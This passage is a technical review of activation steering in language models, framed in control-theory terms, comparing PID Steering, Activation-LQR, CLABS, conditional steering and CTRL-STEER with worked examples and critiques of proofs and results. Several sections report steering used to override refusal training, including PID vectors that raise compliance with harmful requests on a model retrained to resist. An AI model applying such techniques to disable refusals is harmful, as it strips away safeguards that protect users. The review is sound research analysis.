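In control terms, ablation is proportional action with a gain of one and a setpoint of zero. If a digression raises the projection from 1 to 4, ablation subtracts 4 instead of 1. But it acts only along that one direction, doesn't use past errors and doesn't stop later layers from adding the concept back. It also can't strengthen a concept, and a projection of zero isn't always neutral. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also tests rules that compare the projection with a boundary between two behaviours and change only the tokens on the wrong side.

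### One strength for three prompts

Constant addition has a weakness even when the model never corrects its text, because some prompts respond to it more than others. To illustrate this with invented numbers, let c(t) be how strongly the text expresses a concept at step t:

c(t+1) = 0.8c(t) − 0.2 + gα

Here α is the steering strength and g is how strongly the prompt responds to it. Without steering, c settles at −1. With steering, it settles at

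c* = −1 + gα/0.2

Suppose the experimenter wants c to be 1, and the text breaks down at any strength α above 6. The table compares a constant strength of 4 with a controller that measures c and adjusts α until c reaches 1 or α reaches 6.

| Response of the prompt (g) | Strength needed | Level with α = 4 | Level with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |

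The constant strength suits only the second prompt. The controller also gets the first one right. The third would need a strength of 8, so no controller that only adjusts α can bring it to 1. Feedback can remove differences between prompts only when the strength they need is within the limit.

Experimenters often choose the constant strength by averaging over a few prompts. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, with five questions for each combination. It kept the combination that produced the most of the desired trait on average, provided the average coherence score was at least 75, and then refined the strength in steps of 0.1. An average can look good even when few individual prompts are right. In the example, a strength of about 3.43 gives an average level of exactly 1, but the levels for the three prompts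 settle at 2.43, 0.71 and −0.14.

In practice, the highest usable steering strength can be low. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B while the model answered 313 harmful requests. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent but only one was harmful, so the steering had almost no effect. At strength 3, only 63 answers were coherent, and at strength 5 only four were. Any useful range of strengths for these vectors must therefore be narrow.

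A controller that measures the model's state can also push only so hard before the text degrades. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) describes one built to reduce toxic language and tested at increasingly demanding setpoints. With Llama-3-8B, a moderate setpoint cut the share of toxic answers from 39.7% to 2.7%. Doubling the setpoint cut it to 0.3%, but the text became mostly repetition, with the share of distinct words falling to 4%, compared with 26% without steering. At the same setpoint, the paper's main method, Activation-LQR, which plans the push across layers, kept the text much more varied but left 3.7% of answers toxic. The limit therefore depends partly on how the experimenter distributes the push, not only on its size.

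### Why prompts respond differently

Braun studied how reliably steering works in Llama 2, using 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose training examples gave similar difference vectors, and for those where the vector clearly separated examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Vectors built from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer with all of them. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours.

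Braun also notes that steering can be counterproductive on some samples, even when its average effect is in the intended direction. In the example, such a prompt would have a negative g. With g = −0.05 and a constant strength of 4, c settles at −2 instead of −1. Feedback makes this worse, because the controller responds to the low c by raising α to the ceiling of 6, which drives c down to −2.5. A controller can compensate for a weak response, but it needs the correct sign of g.

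*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* offers a geometric explanation for the differences. For each prompt, an ideal direction leads from the model's usual answer to a fluent answer that expresses the concept. A steering vector averages over many prompts, so for any one prompt it also points partly sideways. The sideways part can help the concept appear or favour competing concepts.

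The researchers tested this with 100 concepts by shrinking the sideways part of each vector. It then took a higher strength to make the concept appear, and also a higher strength to make the text break down. Both the response and the ceiling therefore depend on the vector as well as on the prompt. A better vector might widen the usable range, but only if it raises the ceiling by more than it raises the strength needed for the concept to appear.

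They also tested whether one can predict the right strength for a prompt. They checked whether pairs of prompts for the same concept that had similar ideal directions also needed similar strengths before the concept appeared. The correlation was −0.034, too small to distinguish from zero. This is compatible with Braun's result, because the similarity of difference vectors might predict which behaviours are steerable but not how a particular prompt will respond. Other features of a prompt might still predict its response. If none do, an experimenter can't set the right strength for each prompt in advance and has to measure the effect as the model runs.

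### How the choice of tokens changes the range

The maximum usable strength also depends on which tokens the researchers steer. In the same study, it was far lower when they steered both the prompt and the answer than when they steered only the answer. It was also low, at 5 in both models, when they steered every token of the prompt but none of the answer.

The researchers defined the maximum as the smallest strength at which most outputs began to break down, so the practical maximum is lower. They also limited answers to 32 tokens, which left little time for damage to build up or for the model to correct itself. The maximum for an answer of several hundred tokens could be quite different.

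A low maximum doesn't necessarily mean a narrow range, because steering more tokens also makes each unit of strength more effective. If steering the prompt made g ten times larger and the ceiling ten times lower in the example, the third prompt would still stop at 0.5. To compare two methods, an experimenter needs to know both the strength at which each begins to work and the strength at which the text breaks down.

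### How PID Steering builds its vectors

PID Steering, described in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025), uses control theory to design the steering vector. The method starts with two sets of prompts, one with the desired property and one without it, such as non-toxic and toxic text. It treats the model's layers as successive moments in time. The setpoint at layer k is the average activation on the desired set. The error, r(k), is the setpoint minus the average activation on the other set. This is the usual difference-of-means vector, recalculated at every layer.

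They combine three terms to get the steering vector for that layer:

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The first term is proportional to the present error. The second is integral action, which sums the error over earlier layers instead of earlier moments. The third is derivative action, which responds to the change in the error since the previous layer. When the error is shrinking quickly, this term reduces the push so that the activations don't overshoot the setpoint. The constants K_p, K_i and K_d are the gains.

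In the layer-by-layer version of the method, Nguyen and colleagues add u(k) to the activations of the undesired set before they compute the next layer, so the error at layer k+1 reflects all the corrections so far. This produces one vector for each layer, and they use the same vectors for every new prompt. In the simpler version, they measure all the errors on the unsteered model, so no correction affects a later measurement.

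### What the integral term can cancel

Nguyen and colleagues argue that ordinary steering vectors amount to proportional action and therefore leave a steady-state error. They approximate the error at the next layer as

e(k+1) = A[e(k) − u(k)] + w(k)

Here e is the average error, A describes how the layer passes on small changes, and w is a disturbance. If u(k) equals e(k), the steering removes all of the current error, but the next layer still has an error of w because the disturbance enters after the correction. The integral term can remove this error by building up a value that offsets w.

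The disturbance comes mainly from differences between prompts. Some pairs of desired and undesired prompts are further apart than others, and the layer responds differently to each pair, so a correction based on the average doesn't fit them all. The disturbance also includes the layer's nonlinearity, but not the effect of any text the model writes.

Integral action can cancel only a matched disturbance, meaning one in a direction that steering at the previous layer can reach. If the layer removes every change that could offset some part of w, no choice of u(k) will cancel that part. Complete cancellation also requires A and w to stop changing from layer to layer. That condition can hold only roughly in a language model, because it has only a few dozen layers and they do different things.

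The stability proof also contains an error. Nguyen and colleagues bound the size of the error and its running sum with a two-by-two matrix whose rows are (q, m) and (1, 1). Here q limits how much of the error survives a layer under proportional action, and m limits the strength of the integral term. The bound shrinks with depth only if both of the matrix's eigenvalues, which set how fast repeated multiplication makes it grow or shrink, are below 1 in size. They give the equation for the eigenvalues as

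λ² − (q + 1)λ + (q + m) = 0

The last term should be q − m, and with this correction one eigenvalue is always above 1. For example, it is 1.15 when q = 0.5 and m = 0.1, so the bound grows at every layer. The conclusion still holds for a single direction and identical layers, where the integral term opposes the error, but the bound doesn't account for the sign of that term. The proof doesn't show that the error settles for real layers.

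Their simulations do support the general pattern. They applied the method to a randomly initialised 150-layer model and to the trained model Qwen2.5-3B, and measured how much of the original error remained at each layer. With proportional action alone, the error levelled off above zero. Adding integral action brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding derivative action reduced the overshoot.

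### Toxicity results

For the main test, Nguyen and colleagues had two models continue 1,000 prompts from a dataset known for drawing out toxic language, and used a classifier to count the toxic continuations. The most informative comparison is with Mean-AcT, the best rival method on both models, which also computes its vectors layer by layer but uses only the present error. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The results are averages over ten runs.

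| | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, no steering | 4.17 ± 0.32% | 5.80% |
| Toxic, Mean-AcT | 0.68 ± 0.21% | 1.21 ± 0.41% |
| Toxic, PID Steering | 0.51 ± 0.21% | 0.72 ± 0.49% |
| MMLU, no steering | 53.1 | 65.3 |
| MMLU, Mean-AcT | 51.80 ± 0.55 | 64.22 ± 0.40 |
| MMLU, PID Steering | 51.30 ± 0.52 | 64.50 ± 0.36 |

Both methods remove most of the toxicity that the classifier detects. PID Steering lowers MMLU scores by 1.8 points with Gemma and 0.8 with Llama, about the same as Mean-AcT. Its advantage over Mean-AcT is about two answers in 1,000 for Gemma and five for Llama. If the ranges are standard deviations across runs, these gaps are about 1.8 and 2.4 times their standard errors, so the extra terms probably help, but the evidence isn't clear.

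The paper reports an eightfold reduction in toxicity under both the classifier and a language model that judged the answers. The classifier's figures support this, but by the judge's scores toxicity fell by a factor of only 4.6 in Gemma (from 13.42% to 2.90%) and 3.4 in Llama (from 15.00% to 4.36%).

Skifstad and colleagues later repeated the comparison on a wider range of models, using five runs of 1,000 prompts, and found no clear advantage for PID Steering.

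| Share of toxic answers | No steering | Mean-AcT | PID Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 ± 0.54% | 0.50 ± 0.24% | 0.86 ± 0.36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 ± 0.75% | 0.72 ± 0.23% | 0.70 ± 0.16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 ± 0.27% | 0.78 ± 0.25% | 0.96 ± 0.26% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 ± 0.41% | 3.64 ± 0.51% | 3.52 ± 0.55% |

Neither method reduced toxicity in Qwen-2.5-14B. In two smaller models, Mean-AcT produced less toxic text than PID Steering, but the text was also much less predictable, which may mean that Mean-AcT damaged the writing.

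Skifstad and colleagues tested PID Steering as a rival to their own method, and the results of such comparisons depend heavily on tuning. Nguyen and colleagues found that constant addition hardly changed Gemma2-2B, with 3.96% of answers toxic and an MMLU score of 53.0. Skifstad and colleagues reduced toxicity to 1.10% with constant addition, but the MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 35.8. The two teams evidently chose very different trade-offs between reducing toxicity and preserving the MMLU score.

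The second team's results on truthfulness also give little support to PID Steering. Its scores for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B are identical to two decimal places, including the error ranges, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake. PID Steering beat Mean-AcT on only one of the four other models on which the team tested both methods.

### Is PID Steering a closed loop?

Nguyen and colleagues call PID Steering a closed-loop design. Skifstad and colleagues object that it uses control signals computed offline, "effectively yielding an open-loop solution". The objection is right about the finished method when the experimenter adds the vectors. The designer does use feedback while building the vectors layer by layer, because each measurement reflects the earlier corrections. But the vectors stay constant when the model answers a new prompt, so it gets the same push whether that prompt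 makes it respond weakly or strongly to steering.

In the three-prompt example, a design loop that works perfectly arrives at a strength of 3.43, which gives an average level of 1. The individual prompts still settle at 2.43, 0.71 and −0.14, so integral action removes the average error but leaves an error in each prompt.

The objection is weaker if the experimenter uses the PID vector for ablation, because the size of the change then depends on the current projection. Even then, the controller is very limited, with a setpoint of zero and no memory. The simpler version of PID Steering isn't closed loop even during design, since it measures every error on the unsteered model. The objection also applies to the claim that constant addition is a proportional controller. The added vector is proportional to an error, but the experimenter measured that error once, on other prompts.

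The integral term adds up errors over layers, not over tokens, which is the more important limitation for a model that corrects itself through its text. The designer computes the sum from example prompts before the model writes anything. If a steered model then writes "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returns to the question, the next token gets the same vectors as before.

It's less clear that the lack of measurement explains PID Steering's poor results in Qwen-2.5-14B. Skifstad and colleagues' controller, which measures activations during generation, cut toxicity to 0.60%, compared with 3.52% for PID Steering. But adding a constant vector, which like PID Steering involves no measurement during generation, cut it to 0.16% while lowering the MMLU score by 18 points. The PID vectors may have been too weak for this model or pointed in a poor direction.

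Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is more relevant to self-correction. They steered models to comply with harmful requests, using either a plain difference-of-means vector or a PID vector to set the direction. In seven ordinary models, the PID vector raised the success rate by 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points over the plain vector. The test set had about 104 requests, so a gain of two points is about two requests.

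They also tested a version of Gemma2-9B whose developers had trained it to resume refusing after a partly harmful opening. The plain vector succeeded on 77.9% of requests with the ordinary model but only 11.9% with the retrained one. The PID vector succeeded on 79.5% and 34.8%, respectively. A better vector therefore overcame some of the added resistance without a controller tracking what the model wrote.

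We would expect this drop in success if the retrained model corrected itself through its text. But the retraining may also have changed how the model represents refusal, in which case the vector could fail before the model writes a word. Scoring the first sentence of each answer separately from the rest would help distinguish these explanations. If the model corrects itself through its text, more answers should begin by complying and then turn into refusals.

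## Steering that measures the model's state as it runs

Unlike PID Steering, a controller that measures the model's activity during generation can adjust the steering when the model goes off topic or returns to the question. How well this works depends on what the controller measures, how long past errors affect its adjustments, and whether it adjusts from layer to layer or from token to token.

### Deciding when to start steering

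The simplest way to use a measurement is to switch steering on or off. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) pair the usual steering vector v with a condition vector c, which they extract from contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. While the model runs, their program checks how closely the residual stream lines up with c and adds αv only if the match passes a threshold. In one example, a refusal vector on its own made a small Qwen model refuse to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition added, the model answered that question and still refused a harmful request.

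Once the match passes the threshold, the steering is constant, because the program adds the vector at every later step even if the match falls below the threshold again.

Other rules set a new strength for each token. Zhu and Zhu describe Adaptive Activation Steering, which uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The rule pushes harder when the probe gives the current state a lower score. Dynamic Activation Composition compares the next-token probabilities with and without a strong trial push, and steers weakly where the push changes little. This protects text that doesn't need steering, but if a model resisted the push, the rule would steer most weakly where the resistance was strongest.

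Steering that starts after a mistake leaves the mistake in the text, so Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, built a method that deletes it. They trained probes on the attention heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell true answers from false ones, and averaged the outputs of the best 24 to estimate the probability that the answer is going wrong. Their program checks this probability after every token from the tenth onwards. When it passes 0.4, the program deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with steering. It sets the steering strength in proportion to the probability at that moment and keeps it fixed until the answer ends.

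They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Constant steering of every answer | 76.1 |
| Steering after detection, without rewinding | 62.1 |
| Steering after detection, with rewinding | 80.6 |
| The same, but with one strength for all detected answers | 82.1 |

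Without rewinding, steering did worse than no steering. This may be because the model builds on the mistake it has already written, as models did with plausible errors in the studies of amplification. Steering mid-sentence might also make the answer less informative.

Rewinding removes the faulty words and their stored keys and values, whereas a restart such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" leaves both in place. But most of the gain may come from inspecting a draft and then steering a fresh answer with ordinary constant steering, rather than from following the text closely. Of 407 detections at this threshold, 304 came within the first ten tokens. The checks begin at the tenth token, so in those cases rewinding meant starting the answer again. Going back to the beginning every time scored 81.6, and checking only after the model had finished its answer scored 82.0.

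### How Activation-LQR controls each layer

Skifstad and colleagues measure and correct the model at every layer. For each layer, they compute the usual difference-of-means vector for the desired property. Its length is μ, and v is the same vector rescaled to length one. The projection v·z then measures how strongly the current activation z expresses the property. The setpoint for this feature strength is

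β* = λμ

where λ is a number that the experimenter chooses. Multiplying by μ adjusts the setpoint to each layer, since the typical size of the activations varies from layer to layer.

To choose a good push, the controller also needs a model of what each layer does to it. Transformer layers are nonlinear, but for small changes around a typical activation, Skifstad and colleagues approximate layer k as

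δz(k+1) ≈ A(k)δz(k) + u(k)

Here δz is the deviation from a reference activation, u is the push, and A is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in each input number affects each output number.

With a linear model, they can use the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method from the 1960s. It gives every layer a cost with two parts, one that grows with the square of the deviation and one that grows with the square of the push. Working backwards from the last layer, it finds the pushes with the lowest total cost. The solution takes the form of a matrix of gains for each layer, K, and the steering law is

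u = (β* − v·z)Kv

The part in brackets is the current error. Multiplying v by K adjusts the direction and size of the push to account for how the later layers will change it. For example, if those layers amplify changes in some direction, a small push in that direction may be enough.

Suppose the setpoint is 10 and Kv equals 0.5v. A token with a feature strength of 4 gets a push of 3v, and a token with a strength of 9 gets 0.5v. If the strength is 12, the push is −v, which reduces the strength towards the setpoint.

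Computing the Jacobians again for every token would be very slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute K once and reuse it. This works only if a layer responds similarly to small changes on different prompts. They compared Jacobians from 50 inputs to Gemma-2-2B on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was only around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on the same subject. The linear model is therefore least reliable in the middle layers, where experimenters most often steer. Steering this way slows Llama-3-8B from 47 tokens per second to 34.

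### The tracking bound and the missing memory

Skifstad and colleagues prove a limit on how far the activations can stray from the reference by layer k:

‖δz(k)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k,1)‖ ‖δz(1)‖ + Σ ‖Φ(k,i+1)‖ (‖ε(i)‖ + ½L(i)‖δz(i)‖²)

The sum runs over the earlier layers i, and the double bars mean the size of a vector or matrix. Φ is the product of the matrices A − K for the layers in between, so it is small if the controlled layers shrink deviations. ε(i) is the mismatch between the reference and what layer i does to it, and L(i) measures how far the layer departs from its linear approximation. Each layer adds a new error, which the later layers shrink if the control works well.

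In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed under the bound at every layer. But the theorem describes a controller that responds to the whole deviation δz, while the steering law responds only to the part along v. The bound also depends on L, which the researchers estimated from sampled runs. So the bound makes the approach plausible but doesn't guarantee how closely the steering law will hold its setpoint.

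The steering law has no integral term, so anything that keeps lowering the feature strength leaves a steady-state error. An experimenter can compensate by raising λ, just as someone might set a weak thermostat to 22 °C to get 20 °C. But the right amount depends on how strongly the prompt opposes the steering.

Skifstad and colleagues also plan only as far as the last layer. When they compute K, they treat each token as a separate pass through the model and ignore autoregression, so the plan doesn't include the effect of a push on later words. They do apply the law again at every token, so if the generated text returns to the question, the next measurement can register the change and the push can grow. Over the course of an answer, Activation-LQR is therefore a proportional controller, because each push depends on the current measurement and not on past measurements or a prediction of later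 ones. Skifstad and colleagues suggest extending the plan across tokens by treating the random choice of words as a disturbance.

### Results for Activation-LQR

The main test measured toxic continuations of 1,000 prompts. For comparison, the same researchers built Setpoint-PID, a simpler controller that tracks the same setpoint during generation using the three PID terms but no model of the layers.

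| Share of toxic answers | No steering | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | 2.32% | 1.12% |

The paper reports roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold reductions across all models, but its figures show a 17-fold reduction for Qwen-2.5-32B and only a fivefold one for Llama-3.1-70B. MMLU scores hardly changed in the four smaller models in the table, although perplexity rose from 9.0 to 12.3 in Gemma-2-2B and from 6.7 to 8.4 in Llama-3-8B.

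Steering for truthfulness also had a large effect, sometimes with a larger drop in general performance. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B improved from 46.2 to 63.6 with no loss on MMLU. Qwen-2.5-32B rose from 55.3 to 84.7, but its MMLU score fell from 82.8 to 75.4.

At the moderate setpoint λ = 1, Activation-LQR left 13.2% of Llama-3-8B's answers toxic, compared with 2.7% for Setpoint-PID in the earlier comparison of setpoints. One would expect a larger remaining error from a controller that penalizes every push and never adds up its errors, as an integral term would. However, the two controllers differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the integral term. Activation-LQR has the advantage at more extreme setpoints.

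### How CLABS chooses which tokens to steer

Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), from Eshraghi and colleagues, steers at a fixed strength and switches the steering on or off for each token. The experimenter sets a budget, the share of tokens to steer.

The method begins with an alignment score. The program projects the residual stream onto the steering direction, or onto the opposite direction if the aim is to suppress a behaviour. It then subtracts the average projection and divides by the standard deviation, both measured beforehand on calibration texts. A score s(t) of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation closer to the target behaviour than usual. With s* as the setpoint, the error and its running average are

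e(t) = s* − s(t)

E(t) = (1 − w)E(t−1) + w·e(t)

E is a leaky integral, and w is the fraction it loses at each step. The probability of steering the token is

p(t) = p0 + κp·e(t) + κi·E(t)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The constant p0 is the bias, and κp and κi are the proportional and integral gains. Finally, the program makes a random draw and adds αv with probability p(t). Eshraghi and colleagues set w to 0.2, so E covers roughly the last five tokens, and they adjust p0 until the share of steered tokens matches the budget.

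CLABS measures the score at layer 16, just before adding the vector at that layer. Earlier additions of the vector can affect this measurement only through the generated text, so CLABS is a feedback loop through that text, run by the experimenter instead of the model.

The same researchers built a version without memory, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), which steers a token whenever the projection falls below a threshold. They choose the threshold to match the budget. Because CFP has no memory, it treats a brief dip in alignment the same as the start of a long drift.

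### Stability and the error that remains

For their analysis, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that the score follows a simple rule:

s(t+1) = φs(t) + (1 − φ)β0 + g·m(t) + noise

Here m(t) is 1 if the program steers the token and 0 if it doesn't. The constant φ is the share of the score that carries over to the next token, β0 is the level without steering, and g is how much a single push raises the next score. They prove that the loop is stable if

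0 ≤ φ − gκp < 1 and 0 ≤ gκi < (2 − w)(1 + φ − gκp)/w

The first condition prevents the proportional correction from overshooting and reversing the error. The second limits the integral gain, and the limit is higher when the memory is longer. When the loop settles, the remaining error is

e = [(1 − φ)(s* − β0) − g·p0] / [1 − φ + g(κp + κi)]

With φ = 0.8, g = 0.5, s* = 1, β0 = −0.5, p0 = 0.5 and κp = 0.4, the numerator is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Without an integral term (κi = 0), the denominator is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and the error is 0.125. With κi = 0.6, the denominator is 0.7 and the error falls to about 0.071. These gains are well within the stable range when w = 0.2, because gκi is 0.3 and the limit is 14.4.

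The error doesn't reach zero because holding the score at 1 requires steering 60% of tokens. The bias p0 supplies only 50%, and the feedback adds to that only while there is an error. Once the loop settles, the leaky average E equals the error, so the integral term has the same effect as adding κi to the proportional gain, like the plain average of past errors in the earlier example. A true integrator would keep its value after the error reached zero, so it could keep supplying the missing 10 percentage points.

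Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that the leaky integral reduces the offset but doesn't remove it. They also note that the formula holds p0 fixed, whereas in their experiments they readjust p0 for every choice of gains, so the formula can't predict which method will do best.

The analysis also assumes that p(t) stays between its limits, which is unlikely at the paper's gains. With κp = 1, a change of one standard deviation in the score moves p(t) across its whole range. If the scores are normally distributed with the standard deviation measured in calibration, p(t) is at 0 or 1 for at least 60% of tokens. CLABS may then work much like the threshold in CFP, with a little randomness near the boundary. The paper gives no estimates of φ and g for the models, so readers can't check whether the chosen gains meet the stability condition.

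### Results for CLABS and CFP

Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B towards fear or sadness and scored the text with a separate classifier. CLABS steered about half the tokens and produced 89–92% of the shift from steering every token. With the fewest tokens steered, CLABS and CFP produced two to three times the shift of methods that chose tokens at random or steered where the model was uncertain about the next word.

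They measured fluency by applying the vector for reducing toxicity while the models answered ordinary instructions. The table gives the perplexity of the answers.

| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| Half, chosen at random | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| All | 41.2 | 36.9 |

The damage depends on which tokens get the push as well as how many. Steering a random half of the tokens raised perplexity in Gemma by 7.2, while CLABS raised it by 0.9 with the same number of pushes. CLABS and CFP differ by only 0.6 in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama, far less than the reported spread of about 2.5 or more. Two other language models judged the answers in the same test, and both preferred CFP's slightly more often than CLABS's.

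A further experiment tested more directly whether memory helps. Each version of the controller steered Gemma on half of the tokens, in answers of up to 64 tokens, to reduce toxicity. Steering with a constant probability lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. The integral term alone lowered it by 0.15, the proportional term alone by 0.21, and the two together by 0.24. The last two results differ by about 1.8 standard errors over three runs, so memory may help a little, but the evidence is weak.

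The chosen gains limit how large the effect can be, because they make CLABS respond only about 18% more strongly to a sustained drift than to rapid fluctuation. With κi at 0.2, a steady error of size 1 raises p(t) by 1.2 in total, before the limits apply, while an error that switches sign at every token changes it by 1.02.

### CTRL-STEER and feedback from the physical world

In robotics, a controller can measure the result itself. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steer OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a robot arm's next movement. They chose ten neurons in its MLPs whose outputs favour words such as "up" and "forward". Their method, CTRL-STEER, sets the activity of all ten neurons to

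α(t) = K_P e(t) + K_I [e(0) + … + e(t)] + K_D [e(t) − e(t−1)]

The error e(t) is the target height or speed of the arm minus the measured one. The target is either twice the arm's starting height or a speed of 30 cm/s. The PID formula is the same as before, but t now counts the arm's movements instead of the model's layers. The gains are 4, 0.5 and 1, and the program keeps α between 0 and 20.

Babu and colleagues include the integral term because they expect the model's training to counteract the steering. The training favours movements that complete the task, and these may conflict with the steering and leave an error that the proportional term can't remove.

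They tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave. The table shows the average success rate over four sets of tasks. In the last row, a neural network replaces the PID formula. It was trained separately for each task, with a reward that combines steering and task success.

| | Height steering | Speed steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | 71.4% |
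| Constant strength of 20 | 27.4% | 1.8% |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Trained controller | 73.9% | 76.1% |

The PID controller preserved success largely because it barely steered. The arm's average height stayed within 4 millimetres of the unsteered height in all four sets. Its average speed was 14.3 cm/s, compared with 14.2 without steering and a target of 30. A constant strength of 20 is also a weak baseline, since at a constant strength of 10, success in the height test averaged 71.3%, as good as with the controller.

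Such a large lasting error is surprising in a controller with an integral term. Suppose the arm starts 1 metre up, which makes the target 2 metres and the error 1 metre. If the arm doesn't rise, the formula gives a strength of about 4 at first and adds 0.5 at every step, so it reaches the limit of 20 after about 30 steps. The runs last up to 900 steps, and a constant strength of 20 ruins most of the tasks. The program therefore probably sums only recent errors, and the settings list a control horizon of 20 steps. Like a leaky sum, a sum over a short window drops old errors and can't remove a lasting error.

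The results on a second benchmark, BridgeData V2, are more encouraging. The PID controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s and task success from 40% to 46%. The trained controller raised them to 21.4 cm/s and 49%. Constant steering reached 25.2 cm/s, but success fell to 15%.

Feedback from the physical world differs from feedback through text in what is measured and in how earlier steps affect later ones. The arm's height in metres isn't calculated from the model's activations, so steering can't distort the measurement, whereas a projection onto a vector is only a proxy for what the experimenter cares about. OpenVLA also computes each movement from the current image alone, so earlier movements affect later ones through the arm's position. If steering lifts the arm too high, the model can respond to the next image, but it has no stored keys and values from earlier steps that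 could make the mistake look intended.

The surroundings can also make the setpoint the wrong target. In the microwave task, constant steering drove the arm into the top of the oven, while the trained controller steered less as the mug went in. A collision also can't be undone, whereas a program can delete ten bad tokens and try again.

### Whether anyone has tested these controllers on a model that resists

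None of these papers tests a controller on the kind of off-topic steering from which Llama-3.3-70B recovers.

| Method | What it measures | When it reacts | Language or robot models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering | Match with a condition vector | Once, then stays on | Chat models with up to 32 billion parameters |
| Backtracking | Probes for truthfulness | At the first detection, then constant | Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 |
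| Activation-LQR | Feature strength at every layer | At each layer, for every token | Eight main models, up to Llama-3.1-70B |
| CLABS | Alignment at one layer | At each token | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| CTRL-STEER | Height or speed of a robot arm | At each movement | OpenVLA and X-VLA |

The two models in the CLABS experiments are a poor choice for studying resistance. McKenzie and colleagues found visible recovery in fewer than 1% of answers from models of the same families and sizes. Eshraghi and colleagues also used the base versions, which were not trained as assistants and may be less likely to return to a question.

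CLABS controls only how often it steers, so it couldn't steer harder than constant steering does. If a model kept moving its text away from the target, the score would fall and p(t) would rise to 1, and CLABS would then steer every token at a fixed strength. Llama-3.3-70B recovers under that kind of steering, though stronger steering might overcome the recovery.

Activation-LQR has no such ceiling, since its push grows with the error. Llama-3.1-70B is also the same size as Llama-3.3-70B and closely related to it. But a polite continuation of a toxic prompt isn't a mistake, so there is nothing for the model to correct. Skifstad and colleagues also steered models towards arbitrary concepts, such as football and churches, in stories that began "Once upon a time". There was again nothing to correct, because a story can be about anything.

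Their closest test involved models trained to refuse harmful requests. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B refused all 104 requests. Under Activation-LQR it never refused explicitly, but it complied with only 14% of the requests and responded to the rest with text that was neither a refusal nor an answer. Applying the same law at every token position, instead of only the newest one, raised compliance to 77%.

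This could be resistance, with the model steering its own text towards something harmless. Skifstad and colleagues suspect instead that complying is related to not refusing but is a separate feature, and that their vector captured mainly not refusing. A controller that used this vector to measure the model's state could keep the measurement exactly on target without getting the model to comply. They scored each answer as a whole, so the results don't show whether the model began to comply and then stopped.

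## What adaptive steering needs when the model also corrects itself

The performance of a controller with fixed gains depends on how strongly the text responds to a push. A model that corrects its own text weakens that response, and a restart may change it partway through an answer. A controller that keeps estimating the response while the model writes might help. Engineers call this adaptive control, but papers on steering use "adaptive" much more loosely.

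### What counts as adaptive control

*PIXEL* (2025) lists under "adaptive control" methods that scale the steering strength with a probe or set it with a small gating network. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) uses "adaptive" for a strength that starts high and falls as the model writes, so that steering starts a chain of reasoning and the model then finishes it. In control terms this second method is open loop, because the strength follows a fixed schedule and doesn't depend on any measurement.

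Textbooks classify control methods by what changes while the system runs. Feedback with fixed gains changes only the push, as in Activation-LQR, CLABS and the PID version of CTRL-STEER.

Gain scheduling also changes the gains, using a table the designer prepares in advance. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Gain Scheduling*, explain that the designer picks a measurable variable that reflects changes in the system and tunes a controller at several values of it. During operation, the controller uses the gains tuned for the closest value or interpolates between them. Flight controllers, for example, can choose their gains by airspeed and altitude.

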